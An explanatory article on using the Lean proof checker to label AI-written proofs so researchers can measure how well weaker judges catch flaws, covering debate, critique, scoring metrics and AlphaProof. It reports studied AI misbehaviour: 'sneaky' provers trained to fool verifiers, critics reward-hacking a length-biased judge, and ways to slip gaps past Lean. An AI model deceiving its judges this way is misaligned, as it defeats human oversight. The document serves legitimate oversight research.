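# Using Lean to test whether judges can tell sound AI-written proofs from flawed ones

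## What Lean certifies, and why researchers want it for testing oversight

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical theorems and proofs as code that a computer can check. Leonardo de Moura created it in 2013, according to *About*, a history by Lean FRO, the non-profit that now develops the language. Tools like Lean are called proof assistants, and mathematicians use them for results that human referees find hard to check.

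Lean may also be useful in AI safety research. Suppose an AI system writes a mathematical argument in ordinary prose, and a person or a weaker AI model has to decide whether it is sound. To measure how good that judge is, an experimenter needs the right answer from another source. Lean may be able to supply it, even where no human expert can.

### A judge weaker than the system

People train and correct AI systems largely by marking their outputs as good or bad. This works as long as the person marking can tell the difference. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task requires. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes the common picture of this problem, in which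 a weaker but trusted judge wants useful work from a powerful model that nobody has reason to trust, without accepting the model's mistakes.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-generated manuscripts, and three were removed from the collection the next day. The Indian Express reported that one contained a sign error, a plus or minus in the wrong place, which invalidated an argument and a construction that the other two relied on. Such an error is elementary but hard to find in several hundred research papers, and a reader who finds none has learned little about whether any remain.

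The judge may be wrong, but the greater problem for a researcher is that nobody may be able to tell. Suppose a judge reads a hundred AI-written proofs and accepts ninety. If ninety-one were sound, the judge probably did well, but if only forty were sound, the judge accepted at least fifty flawed proofs. Without an independent count of the sound proofs, a researcher can't distinguish these cases or tell whether a new way of helping the judge worked.

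### Sandwiching, and where it runs out

Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) proposed using existing models to study the problem. The researcher picks a task at which the model does better than one group of people and worse than another, so that it is sandwiched between them, and then tries to help the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgments. Cotra's running example was medical advice from GPT-3, an early large language model that was trained on a great deal of medical text but tended to answer like a random internet user. The test was whether people without medical training could get sound advice from it, with doctors taking part only at the end, to score the result.

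Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into a small experiment. They recruited ten people, five for each of two multiple-choice tests. MMLU contains exam questions from high-school to professional level. QuALITY asks about a story of about 5,000 words, which participants had five minutes to work with. Participants could chat with an AI assistant that was often wrong. With its help, they scored about 10 percentage points above the assistant alone and up to 36 points above their unaided scores.

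The experiment also showed how hard it is to meet sandwiching's assumption that the judges lack something the model has. In each group, one participant did so much better than the rest without help (84% against 57% on MMLU) that the researchers left that person out of the results. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that participants were less likely to answer an MMLU question correctly when they had gone beyond a single exchange with the assistant. That pattern fits a simple strategy in which participants answer the question themselves if they know the answer and otherwise accept the assistant's answer. A person and a model can do better together than either does alone this way, without anybody having judged an argument. The benefit also shrinks as models improve, because there are fewer questions on which the person knows something the model does not.

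Harder questions would keep judges from relying on their own knowledge, but fewer experts can check the judges' verdicts on them. Current work still depends on those experts. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), which studies non-experts directing a model to write software, takes expert supervision as the target and measures the gap. Once a model passes the best experts in a field, nobody is left to score the judge. In mathematics this may not be far off. Vamsi Pritham Pingali, a mathematician at the Indian Institute of Science, told The Indian Express that an internal OpenAI model had already "solved entire research programmes".

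Cotra anticipated this gap in an appendix, where she asked how anyone would verify that a model was doing its best when no better reference existed. Her working assumption was that if the same tools helped people at several levels of ability, the tools would probably keep working when the model moved from slightly below the best humans to slightly above them. This is a sensible guess, but sandwiching cannot test it, because the test would need a model that surpasses the experts whose judgments serve as the reference.

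### How Lean checks a proof

The proofs in journals and textbooks are informal proofs, written in ordinary mathematical prose that skips steps and leaves the reader to fill them in. A formal proof spells out every step in a language with fixed rules, so checking it takes no insight and a computer can do it.

Lean's rules rest on the idea of a type. Programming languages use types to keep different kinds of object apart: the number 3 has the type `Nat`, for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and a programmer who puts a piece of text where a `Nat` belongs gets an error. Lean extends this to mathematics by treating a statement as a type as well, whose objects are the proofs of that statement. As Lean's *Propositions and Proofs*, a chapter of a textbook on the language, explains, to prove a statement `p` is to write down an expression, or term, of type `p`. To check the proof is to check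 that the term really has that type. An implication "if p then q" becomes the type of functions that take any proof of p and return a proof of q. Here is a complete theorem of this kind:

```lean
theorem t1 (p q : Prop) : p → q → p := fun hp => fun hq => hp
```

The statement, written between the last colon and `:=`, is that if p holds, then if q holds, p holds. The proof comes after `:=` and is a function that takes a proof of p (named `hp`) and a proof of q (named `hq`) and returns `hp`.

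For serious theorems, such terms are far too large to write by hand, so people mostly write tactics. A tactic is an instruction such as "rewrite the goal using this equation" or "split into two cases", and running it builds a piece of the term. Tactics can be elaborate programs with bugs, and either a person or an AI system can choose which ones to use. This doesn't affect correctness, because every finished term goes to the kernel, a small program that, in the words of the Lean reference manual, "does nothing other than check proof terms". A bug in a tactic can make a good proof fail, but the kernel will still reject a bad one. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, the reader has to trust only the kernel and such things as the computer and its operating system, however complex the program that produced the proof.

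Lean is attractive for oversight because nobody has to trust, or even understand, the system that wrote the formal proof. There are still ways to cheat by getting around the kernel, however. The Lean manual's chapter on validating proofs groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with possibly malicious ones, and lists stricter checks for them than everyday use requires.

A proof also has to start from somewhere. Lean's starting points are its axioms, statements that the kernel takes as given. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three of them:

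- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Classical.choice`: if a type has at least one member, one may pick a member from it.
- `Quot.sound`: when a construction groups related objects together, those objects become equal in the result.

A user can add further axioms, and Lean cannot check that they are consistent. *Axioms*, another chapter of the Lean manual, gives an example in which a user declares a false axiom and then proves that 2 = 5. The kernel accepts the proof because it follows from the axiom.

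One such axiom, `sorryAx`, can prove any statement, and people often use it through the word `sorry`. The word stands in for a proof that nobody has written yet, so that people can sketch a long argument first and fill in the parts later. Lean prints a warning where `sorry` occurs, but a theorem that relies on another theorem containing `sorry` gets the same blue check marks in the editor as a finished one. The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, reveals such gaps by listing every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. If the list contains anything besides the three standard axioms, the reader should find out why.

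Few people write proofs from the axioms alone. Most proofs use Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that Lean's users started in 2017 and that human reviewers maintain. A proof refers to a library theorem by name without including that theorem's proof. The course notes *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* point out that this makes a library of 283,000 theorems workable.

### An example: the sum of two even numbers

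The course handout *Prove that the sum of two even integers is even* gives the usual informal proof of that claim. If x and y are even, then x = 2k and y = 2p for some whole numbers k and p. So x + y = 2k + 2p = 2(k + p), which is twice a whole number and therefore even.

In Lean, for natural numbers, the theorem needs a definition of "even" and a proof:

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

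theorem even_add_even (x y : Nat) (hx : IsEven x) (hy : IsEven y) :
    IsEven (x + y) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := hx      -- hk is the fact x = 2 * k
  obtain ⟨p, hp⟩ := hy      -- hp is the fact y = 2 * p
  exact ⟨k + p, by rw [hk, hp, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first line defines a number n as even if there exists (`∃`) some k with n = 2k. The formal statement comes next, and gives the theorem's name, its assumptions and, after the colon, its conclusion, `IsEven (x + y)`. Everything after `by` is the proof, which is written in tactics and which Lean accepts. The two `obtain` lines extract from the assumptions a k with x = 2k and a p with y = 2p. The last line gives k + p as the number whose double is x + y, and proves this by rewriting x as 2k and y as 2p and then applying `Nat.mul_add`, the rule for multiplying out a bracket.

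The author of the handout notes that the proof has to use two different letters. A careless writer who puts x = 2k and y = 2k, and concludes that x + y = 2(k + k), has covered only the case in which x and y are the same number. The same slip in Lean looks like this:

```lean
theorem careless (x y : Nat) (hx : IsEven x) (hy : IsEven y) :
    IsEven (x + y) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := hx
  obtain ⟨k, hk'⟩ := hy     -- the same letter again
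  exact ⟨k + k, by rw [hk, hk', Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

Lean rejects this version. Reusing a letter does not make two numbers equal, so Lean treats the second k as a new number, marks the old one with a dagger, and stops with an unsolved goal: `2 * k✝ + 2 * k = 2 * k + 2 * k`. That equation holds when the two numbers happen to coincide and fails otherwise, which is precisely the hole in the prose. (The rewriting step leaves the term unfinished, so the kernel never receives a complete proof to check.)

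Lean's acceptance of the first version establishes that the formal statement holds for every pair of natural numbers, given the axioms and this definition of `IsEven`. Its rejection of the second version shows only that this attempt at a proof failed. The theorem is word for word the one Lean had just accepted, and it is still true. An attempt can even fail for reasons unrelated to mathematics. If the writer of the first version had misspelt `Nat.mul_add`, Lean would have rejected that too. To establish that a statement is false, somebody has to write a proof of its negation, which the kernel then checks like any other proof.

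### The kernel as an answer key

Bowman and colleagues had already scored answers without experts. MMLU and QuALITY both come with answer keys, so the team checked participants' answers against those, and described this as a relaxation of Cotra's design, "labels in place of experts". But whoever wrote the keys had to know the answers. Lean could extend this idea to questions that nobody could have answered beforehand.

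Under the proposal, an AI system writes informal proofs of theorems, difficult enough that the judges struggle to check them. People or other AI systems write each theorem and its argument in Lean, and the kernel checks the result. The judges don't see the Lean version. They read the prose, with whatever help the experiment allows, and declare each proof sound or flawed. Researchers then compare their answers with labels based on the Lean results. The kernel applies the same rules however difficult the theorem is, so researchers could track a judge's accuracy from problems that experts can mark to problems that they can't. This would test Cotra's working assumption.

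Until recently, translating proofs into Lean would have made this far too laborious. Autoformalization, in which an AI system does the translation, has changed that, and the mathematician Tom Hales wrote in October 2026 that it "has become a practical reality in 2026". It is still far from complete. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's repository lists 300 of its 719 main results, about 42%, as formalized in Lean. The other 419 have no verdict from Lean, which is not evidence against them. A test that used only the 300 could mislead if the arguments that are hard to translate are also the ones that judges find hardest.

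Cotra's own essay gives a reason to doubt the whole plan. She wanted researchers to work on "fuzzy" tasks, where no simple algorithm can tell good work from bad, and she excluded the game of Go because its rules determine who has won. Formal mathematics is rather like Go in this respect, since a developer can train a model directly on the kernel's verdicts without a judge. The objection applies to using Lean to *train* systems and then claiming progress on oversight. It applies less to using Lean to *score* judges, who never see the verdict and have to weigh an argument in prose, where no algorithm can decide for them. Whether skill at judging mathematical prose carries over to judging medical advice is still an open question.

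However, the kernel checks a formal proof of a formal statement, while the judge reads prose. The formal statement may not match the meaning of the prose theorem, an error known as misformalization, and the formal proof may use a different argument from the prose proof. Suppose an AI system is asked to translate into Lean the careless argument about even numbers, which uses one letter where it needs two. It may well produce the first version above, since that is the one that works. The kernel would then accept a proof of a true theorem, but the prose proof would still be flawed. A judge who had spotted the mistake would be right, but an experimenter who took the kernel's verdict as the answer would mark that judge wrong. Nothing in Lean guards against this. The kernel treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so that, in the words of the Lean textbook, proofs "carry no information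 beyond the fact that p is true".

The problem has already come up in research mathematics. OpenAI released a Lean formalization with its claimed result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Indian Express reported that a preprint on the formalization argued that the formal proof did not match the argument in the paper. If the preprint is right, readers still have to read the paper to know whether its argument holds up.

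## Designing the experiment: judges, conditions and scores

The experiment compares judges' verdicts on AI-written prose proofs with labels the researcher worked out beforehand with Lean's help. Each label has to describe the prose argument itself, because Lean can accept a theorem even when the prose proof is flawed.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a study that uses Lean to test whether human judges can tell sound AI-written proofs from flawed ones. A few projects come close. In *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026), people graded prose proofs side by side with the accompanying code, some of it in Lean. Lean was therefore part of what they graded, and the first correct solutions to three of the challenge questions had no Lean version. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) weighs existing human assessments of proofs that OpenAI's model had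 also formalized. *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (2026) describes a controlled study with seven participants, but they translated given proofs into Lean and did not judge any. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) compares human and model judges on AI-written proofs, but does not use Lean to label the proofs. The design therefore has to borrow from oversight experiments that got their correct answers from sources other than Lean.

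### Who judges

A judge should be weaker than the system that wrote the proof but still able to follow part of the argument. Lay people are cheap to recruit and suit easy mathematics. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used them to judge solutions to grade-school word problems. The researchers trained one language model, the prover, to write solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, to predict which solutions were correct. The prover earned reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in a "helpful" role and with incorrect ones in a "sneaky" role. A program labelled a solution correct if its final answer matched the known one, so a bad argument that reached the right number counted as correct.

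Human contractors then had 45 seconds to judge each solution. As training went on, they became more accurate on the helpful solutions and less accurate on the sneaky ones, although the sneaky result comes from a pilot that the researchers call potentially flawed. These judges were weak because of the time limit, since most adults can check such problems when they aren't rushed. Lay readers of research mathematics would be weak judges however long they had, because they can't follow even the first line of a proof and can judge it only by its tone and length.

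Students who have taken a relevant course are probably the best main group of judges. They can often check a step that they could not have found themselves, which is what oversight requires. The researcher would need to exclude students who already know the theorem, because they may answer from memory, as some participants in the experiment by Bowman and colleagues seem to have done. Asking students before they see the proof whether they know the theorem, and whether they could prove it, would identify many of those to exclude.

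Mathematicians cost more, but they are the people who will have to decide whether to believe AI-written proofs, and they find it hard. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford University belongs to the team behind First Proof, which sets research problems for AI systems. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, he says the team learned from the first round "how difficult it can be to check the correctness of the results", partly because the models make mistakes that no human who understood the words would make. One of OpenAI's own attempts looked likely to be correct until experts and others criticized it, according to *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*. Mathematicians from a neighbouring field would make good judges, which would leave the specialists free to check the labels.

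AI models are the cheapest judges, and a researcher can run them thousands of times. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used only AI judges in a study with about five million model calls. They drew 128 questions from each of nine existing datasets, which ranged from reading comprehension to mathematics and science. Every question had one right and one wrong answer, with the dataset's answer key as the ground truth. Four models served as judges, and the strongest of the four also supplied the arguments.

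The results suggest that a judge can be too weak to be worth testing. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did no better after reading a debate than when it answered alone, and on questions without a source text it did worse. Testing a judge as strong as the debaters isn't informative about oversight either, because there is no gap in ability between them, so it is worth measuring that gap first. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had both models in each of their five pairings attempt the tasks alone. In one pairing, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of a set of abstract grid puzzles, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

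Model judges are also a reasonable way to try out an experiment before paying people to take part. Kirchner and colleagues found that incorrect solutions which were harder for small verifiers to detect were also harder for their human contractors to detect. But the problems were grade-school arithmetic, and experiments with model judges can't settle what Kenton and colleagues call a key uncertainty, whether humans will be able to follow the arguments of superhuman systems at all.

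### What help the judge gets

The experiment needs at least four conditions: the judge reads the proof alone, with a critique, with a defense from one model, or with arguments from two models for opposite verdicts. Each judge should see a given proof only once, in a condition chosen at random. Without random assignment, judges with critiques might get easier proofs, which would make the critiques look more helpful than they are.

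In the baseline condition, the judge reads the proof without help, which is close to how people already use AI systems. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the overseer of a deployed model is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. Researchers call this arrangement "consultancy" when the model argues for its answer and responds to the judge's questions. Debate adds an opponent, in the hope that it will point out errors that the judge would have missed and that the first model has no reason to mention.

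Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy on every task in the study. They caution that consultancy was an easy baseline to beat, because they had assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Judges also did better with debate than when they answered the question without help, if the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. When everybody had the same information, as in mathematics, debate gave the weaker judges a small advantage or none.

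The researchers also tested what they call open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it prefers. On questions without a source text, the consultant preferred the right answer 84% of the time. Judges found it about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. In the corresponding form of debate, judges were much better at noticing a wrong choice and somewhat worse at accepting a right one.

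The open form suits an experiment on proofs because the advocate always defends the proof. The proportion of flawed proofs then determines how often the advocate argues for the wrong answer, which other experiments control by assigning sides. If half the proofs are flawed, a judge who always sides with the advocate will be wrong half the time.

A single critique may be the most useful form of help for the resources it takes. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) recounts an experiment on summaries in which people who saw model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws than they found unaided. Elasky and colleagues directly compared critiques with longer debates. Their tasks were 976 programming problems, where test cases determined whether an answer was correct, and 120 grid puzzles, where the answer had to match a hidden grid exactly. One model proposed an answer and argued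 for it. In the debate condition, a critic also said whether it agreed, and why. The judge could see the problem and the answer throughout, as a judge of proofs would.

Debate improved the judges' scores by 7 to 16 percentage points over consultancy in three of the five pairings, and made no difference in the other two. The score was macro-F1, which combines how often each verdict is right with how many of the cases deserving that verdict receive it, then averages the results for the two verdicts. In the three pairings that improved, judges endorsed wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often than under consultancy, and rejected right answers about as often. Nearly all of the improvement came from the critic's opening statement. Further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit, and on the programming problems, using a second consultant instead of a critic didn't either.

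Elasky and colleagues think a critique helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. In one of the unsuccessful pairings, the judge did some checking of its own in 67–82% of the reviewed correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. With a critic, it summarized the objections instead of working through the problem. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the finding is a good reason to have judges of proofs show their working, so that the researcher can see whether they checked an objection or took it on trust.

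The critic also needs a length limit. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model both to solve competition-style mathematics problems and to criticize solutions, with a weaker model as judge. In early runs without a limit, the critic's messages grew longer and it won on almost all prompts, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but the researchers say the limits also kept the critic from explaining itself fully. A gap in a research proof may well take more than 150 words to explain. The critic and the advocate should have the same limit, or length may decide the result.

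Sound proofs need critiques too, because otherwise a judge could tell that a proof was flawed just from the presence of a critique. In the 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues tried two sets of instructions for the critic. One told it to confirm correct solutions and object only to flaws that mattered, and the other told it to make the strongest case against every solution. The first set is closer to how a mathematician would want to use a critic. The second would be worth including because it shows whether a judge can resist a bad objection.

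### What the judge returns

The simplest answer to ask judges for is a verdict of sound or flawed. Anybody can give one and it is easy to score, but it counts as correct even when a judge rejects a flawed proof for a bad reason. For example, a judge who dislikes an unfamiliar notation in step 2 may reject a proof whose real error is in step 9.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) built the *FindTheFlaws* datasets to detect this. The datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban. They contain long solutions that experts have either checked or annotated to show the errors. The researchers asked AI models whether each solution was correct and, if not, what was wrong with it. The mathematics set has 95 correct and 95 flawed solutions, and a model had to find the first error in each flawed one.

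On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the error. The hardest task was to find the fault in arguments that used bad reasoning to reach the right conclusion about whether a computer program worked. The best model identified the fault in 40% of these arguments, and the human experts in 26%. Recchia and colleagues warn that the experts' low agreement may mean that the task is partly ambiguous. Still, a flawed proof of a true theorem also reaches the right conclusion by bad reasoning, so judges in an experiment with Lean should have to identify the faulty step.

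Two readers may disagree about where an argument first goes wrong, even when they have the correct solution. In *FindTheFlaws*, the model o3 was given both the correct and the flawed solution, and it agreed with the solutions' authors about the first error in 91% of the mathematics cases and 79% of the science cases. A judge of proofs should give a step number and a sentence of explanation, and a person who doesn't know which condition the judge was in should decide whether the explanation matches the known flaw. *FindTheFlaws* used a language model for this marking, which the researchers acknowledge as a possible source of bias.

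The third thing to ask judges for is their confidence, as a probability that the proof is sound. Recchia and colleagues asked for probabilities in the first experiment of their confirmation-bias study, in which 192 people answered four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, with right answers that experts had verified. Participants gave a probability before and after talking to an AI model, which they knew to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The model was right on three of every four questions. Participants' final accuracy was 71%, below the 75% they would have reached by always agreeing with the model. Half of them had first read arguments for both answers, which made no difference to accuracy overall, but an exploratory analysis found that it helped when the model was wrong.

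The second experiment gave 106 freelancers far more time. Each answered 48 questions, reading GPT-4's answer to each one and then researching it online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half the participants also received AI-written suggestions about what to look up, but these did not help: the two groups scored 73% and 74%. Participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after their research, even when the answer was wrong. The researchers suspect that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. Similarly, someone who verifies nine routine steps of a proof could easily become more confident in the tenth without checking it. To detect this, the proof experiment should record judges' confidence after their first reading and again after they receive help.

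The usual measure of such probabilities is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, which counts as 1 for a sound proof and 0 for a flawed one. A judge who gives a flawed proof a 90% chance of being sound scores 0.81 on it, and one who says 60% scores 0.36. But a judge can score well just by trusting a model that is usually right. This apparently explains why, in the first experiment, participants who had not seen the arguments for both sides got better Brier scores than those who had. Experimenters should therefore calculate separate Brier scores for sound and flawed proofs.

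### Keeping Lean's verdict from the judge

Judges should see only the theorem and the prose proof, in a uniform format, with no indication of whether a Lean version exists. The researcher fixes the labels before the first session, and the critic, the advocate and the people who run the sessions must not have them. If a critic could run Lean or read the formal proof, it would pass the result on to the judge, and the experiment would mostly measure whether judges trust Lean.

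Judges might also find the answer for themselves, particularly if the proofs and their Lean versions are public. In the second confirmation-bias experiment, participants recorded their screens and were told not to use AI systems such as ChatGPT. At least one gave the task to somebody else, which the rules allowed. In the study of proof formalization, the researchers had to allow for unreported tools in their records of AI use. Supervised sessions with unpublished proofs would avoid most of these problems. Model judges should have no access to Lean or the internet, and the proofs should be newer than the models' training data.

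The choice of proofs can also give away the labels, though less obviously. If every flawed proof had a false conclusion, a judge could ignore the argument and look for a counterexample to the theorem. It would be better to have a sound and a flawed proof of the same true theorem and show them to different judges. The two proofs should also look alike. In one variant of the training that Kirchner and colleagues tried, the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool. They suspected that helpful and sneaky solutions had developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning anything about correctness. If a simple program that uses only length, layout and vocabulary can predict the labels, the judges may be able to do so too.

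Researchers must also decide what to tell judges about the proportion of sound proofs. A judge who expects most proofs to be sound will probably accept more. Telling all judges that half are flawed gives them the same expectation, but it makes them more suspicious than a reader of AI-written proofs might normally be. Researchers can defend either telling judges the proportion or withholding it, if the wording is the same in all conditions. Judges should not learn the right answers until the end, because otherwise they may learn to spot superficial signs of a flawed proof.

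### Scores

Suppose that a judge reads 100 sound and 100 flawed proofs, with these results:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 100 sound proofs | 90 | 10 |
| 100 flawed proofs | 20 | 80 |

The most important number for oversight is the false acceptance rate, the share of flawed proofs that the judge accepts as sound. Here it is 20/100, or 20%. Elasky and colleagues worry about this error in particular because, if a judge's verdicts are used to train a model, accepting a bad answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is fine, while rejecting a good one only withholds a reward.

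A judge could get a false acceptance rate of zero by rejecting everything, so the experiment also needs a score that counts sound proofs. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of sound proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. If *a* is the share of sound proofs that the judge accepts and *f* is the false acceptance rate, then:

```
balanced accuracy = (a + (1 − f)) / 2
                  = (0.90 + 0.80) / 2
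                  = 85%
```

A judge who accepts every proof, rejects every proof or tosses a coin can expect a score of 50%. With ordinary accuracy, by contrast, accepting every proof would score 75% if three-quarters of them were sound. For this reason, Elasky and colleagues reported macro-F1, and Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient in 2026, which is 1 for a perfect judge and around 0 for one who guesses.

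Both of those measures still depend on the mix of proofs. The judge in the table has a macro-F1 of 0.85 and a Matthews coefficient of 0.70. With the same error rates on a set in which only 1 proof in 20 was sound, those scores would fall to 0.60 and 0.36. Balanced accuracy would stay at 85%, so it is better for comparing experiments with different mixes. But it treats the two kinds of error as equally bad. A judge who accepted every sound proof and 30% of the flawed ones would also score 85%, so the false acceptance rate should always appear next to balanced accuracy.

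Neither number tells a reader how far to trust a proof that the judge has accepted. That depends on the base rate, the share *p* of sound proofs in the pile:

```
share of accepted proofs that are sound = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·f)
```

In the experiment, half the proofs are sound, and 90 of the 110 accepted proofs are too, or 82%. Now suppose that an AI system attempts very hard problems and only 1 proof in 20 is sound:

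```
(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 0.045 / 0.235 ≈ 19%
```

In a set of 2,000 such proofs, the judge accepts 90 of the 100 sound ones and 380 of the 1,900 flawed ones. About four in five accepted proofs are therefore flawed, although the judge's error rates are unchanged. For nine in ten accepted proofs to be sound, the false acceptance rate would have to fall from 20% to about 0.5%. An experiment with 100 flawed proofs could not confirm a rate that low, because even if the judge accepted none of them, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%.

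All of this assumes correct labels. But a failed formalization does not show that the prose is flawed, and some proofs with the label "flawed" may in fact be sound. Let *e* be the share of "flawed" labels that are wrong. If the judge accepts these mislabelled proofs as often as other sound ones, then:

```
measured false acceptance rate = (1 − e)·f + e·a
                               = 0.90 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.90
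                               = 27%
```

With 10% of these labels wrong, the judge's false acceptance rate appears to be 27% when it is really 20%. The wrong labels inflate this rate more for better judges. A perfect judge would appear to accept 10% of the flawed proofs, but all of those would be sound proofs mislabeled as flawed.

Labels can be wrong in the other direction too, if an AI translator repairs a flawed argument without reporting it and Lean accepts the result. If 10% of the "sound" labels are also wrong, the judge appears to accept only 83% of the sound proofs (0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.20), and the measured balanced accuracy drops from 85% to 78%. In general, label errors reduce a judge's lead over guessing by a fraction equal to the sum of the two error rates. Here that fraction is 20%, so the lead falls from 35 points to 28. The measured difference between two kinds of help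 would shrink in the same proportion, so the better one should still score higher. This only holds if the label errors are unrelated to the judges' errors. Long, difficult proofs are likely to cause both, and then the simple correction fails.

A larger experiment would reduce random error but would not remove the 7 points of error from wrong labels. With 100 flawed proofs and a measured false acceptance rate of 20%, the 95% margin of error from chance alone is about 8 points either way, and 400 proofs would halve it. Extra judges help less than extra proofs, because ten people who read the same proof are likely to make mistakes at the same step. *FindTheFlaws* handles a similar problem by clustering answers to the same question when it calculates margins of error, and an experiment on proofs should do the same for verdicts on the same theorem.

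## Obtaining the proofs: AlphaProof and the systems that followed

An experiment on judges needs AI-written prose proofs that Lean can help label. Some AI provers write only Lean code, others write only prose, and some recent systems write prose and then translate it into Lean.

If a prover writes only Lean, its theorems are true, assuming the formal statements are right, but judges have nothing to read. Somebody has to write the prose afterwards, so the experiment tests whether judges notice mistakes in the write-up. If a prover writes only prose, the prose contains whatever mistakes the system made while reasoning, but the researcher can't label the proof as sound or flawed until somebody formalizes it or an expert reads it. A system that writes both suits the experiment best, provided the two versions contain the same argument, because the researcher can show judges the prose and use the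 Lean version to label it.

### How AlphaProof finds a proof

AlphaProof writes its proofs only in Lean. Google DeepMind (2024) announced it after the system helped solve four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a competition for school students. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) later explained the method in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature*.

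AlphaProof treats proving as a one-player game. The position is what Lean displays partway through a proof, which is the facts available so far and the goals left to prove. A move is a tactic, and the game ends when Lean accepts a complete proof or time runs out. A neural network with 3 billion parameters takes in the position, suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. It learned first from about 300 billion tokens (fragments of words) of code and mathematical text, and then from about 300,000 Mathlib examples of a position paired with the tactic a person chose there.

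AlphaProof then needed far more problems to practise on than people had written in Lean, so the researchers trained a version of Gemini, Google's language model, to translate them. They started with about 2,500 problems that experts had formalized by hand. Gemini then produced new translations of problems for which the researchers already had a correct formal statement, and a version of AlphaProof with little computing power tried to prove the two statements equivalent. Translations that were proved equivalent became new training examples. Eventually the translation model turned about 1 million problems in ordinary language into about 80 million in Lean, partly by translating each problem in several ways.

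Many of those translations were wrong. On 50 representative IMO problems, the final translator got 60% right on a single attempt, and only 33% in combinatorics. This hardly mattered for training, because AlphaProof can still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated problem. In an experiment with judges, though, mistranslations could lead to wrong labels.

The main training used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for what it tries. AlphaProof received a problem from the pool, was randomly told to prove or disprove it, and searched for a proof. Each tactic lowered the score by one point, so shorter proofs scored higher. If a proof split into parts, only the longest part counted. Lean checked each attempt, and the network learned only from those that succeeded. Because no person had to grade the proofs, the training could run on a large scale. It took about 80,000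 TPU days, equivalent to 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days, and the translations took about 100,000 more.

There are far too many possible sequences of tactics to try them all, so AlphaProof explores them as a tree whose branches are tactics. At each position it follows the tactic with the highest score. In simplified form, the score is:

```
γ^(steps left − 1)  +  c × prior × √(total tries) / (tries of this tactic + 1)
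```

The first part favours tactics that seem to lead to a short proof, because γ is below 1. The second part favours tactics that the search has rarely tried. The prior is the probability that the network assigns to the tactic, and c controls how much the search explores.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and c is 1, and the search has tried one tactic nine times and another not at all. The first has a prior of 0.6 and seems to leave three steps, so it scores 0.81 + 0.18 = 0.99. The second has a prior of only 0.3 and seems to leave six steps, but it scores 0.59 + 0.90 = 1.49, so the search tries it next. When a tactic splits a goal into parts that all need proofs, the search favours the part that looks hardest.

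For the most difficult problems, AlphaProof trains again on the problem itself. Gemini writes variants in Lean, such as special cases, generalizations and smaller results that might help, until there are hundreds of thousands of them. AlphaProof then practises on the variants and the original together. Hubert and colleagues tested how much the extra computing helped on past IMO problems, without geometry, and on problems from the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates:

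| Average computing per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU days, with training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU days, with training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

With training on variants, AlphaProof solved about 76% of the IMO problems in number theory but only 20% of those in combinatorics. An experiment built from the theorems it proved would include very little combinatorics, so the judges' scores might not apply to that subject.

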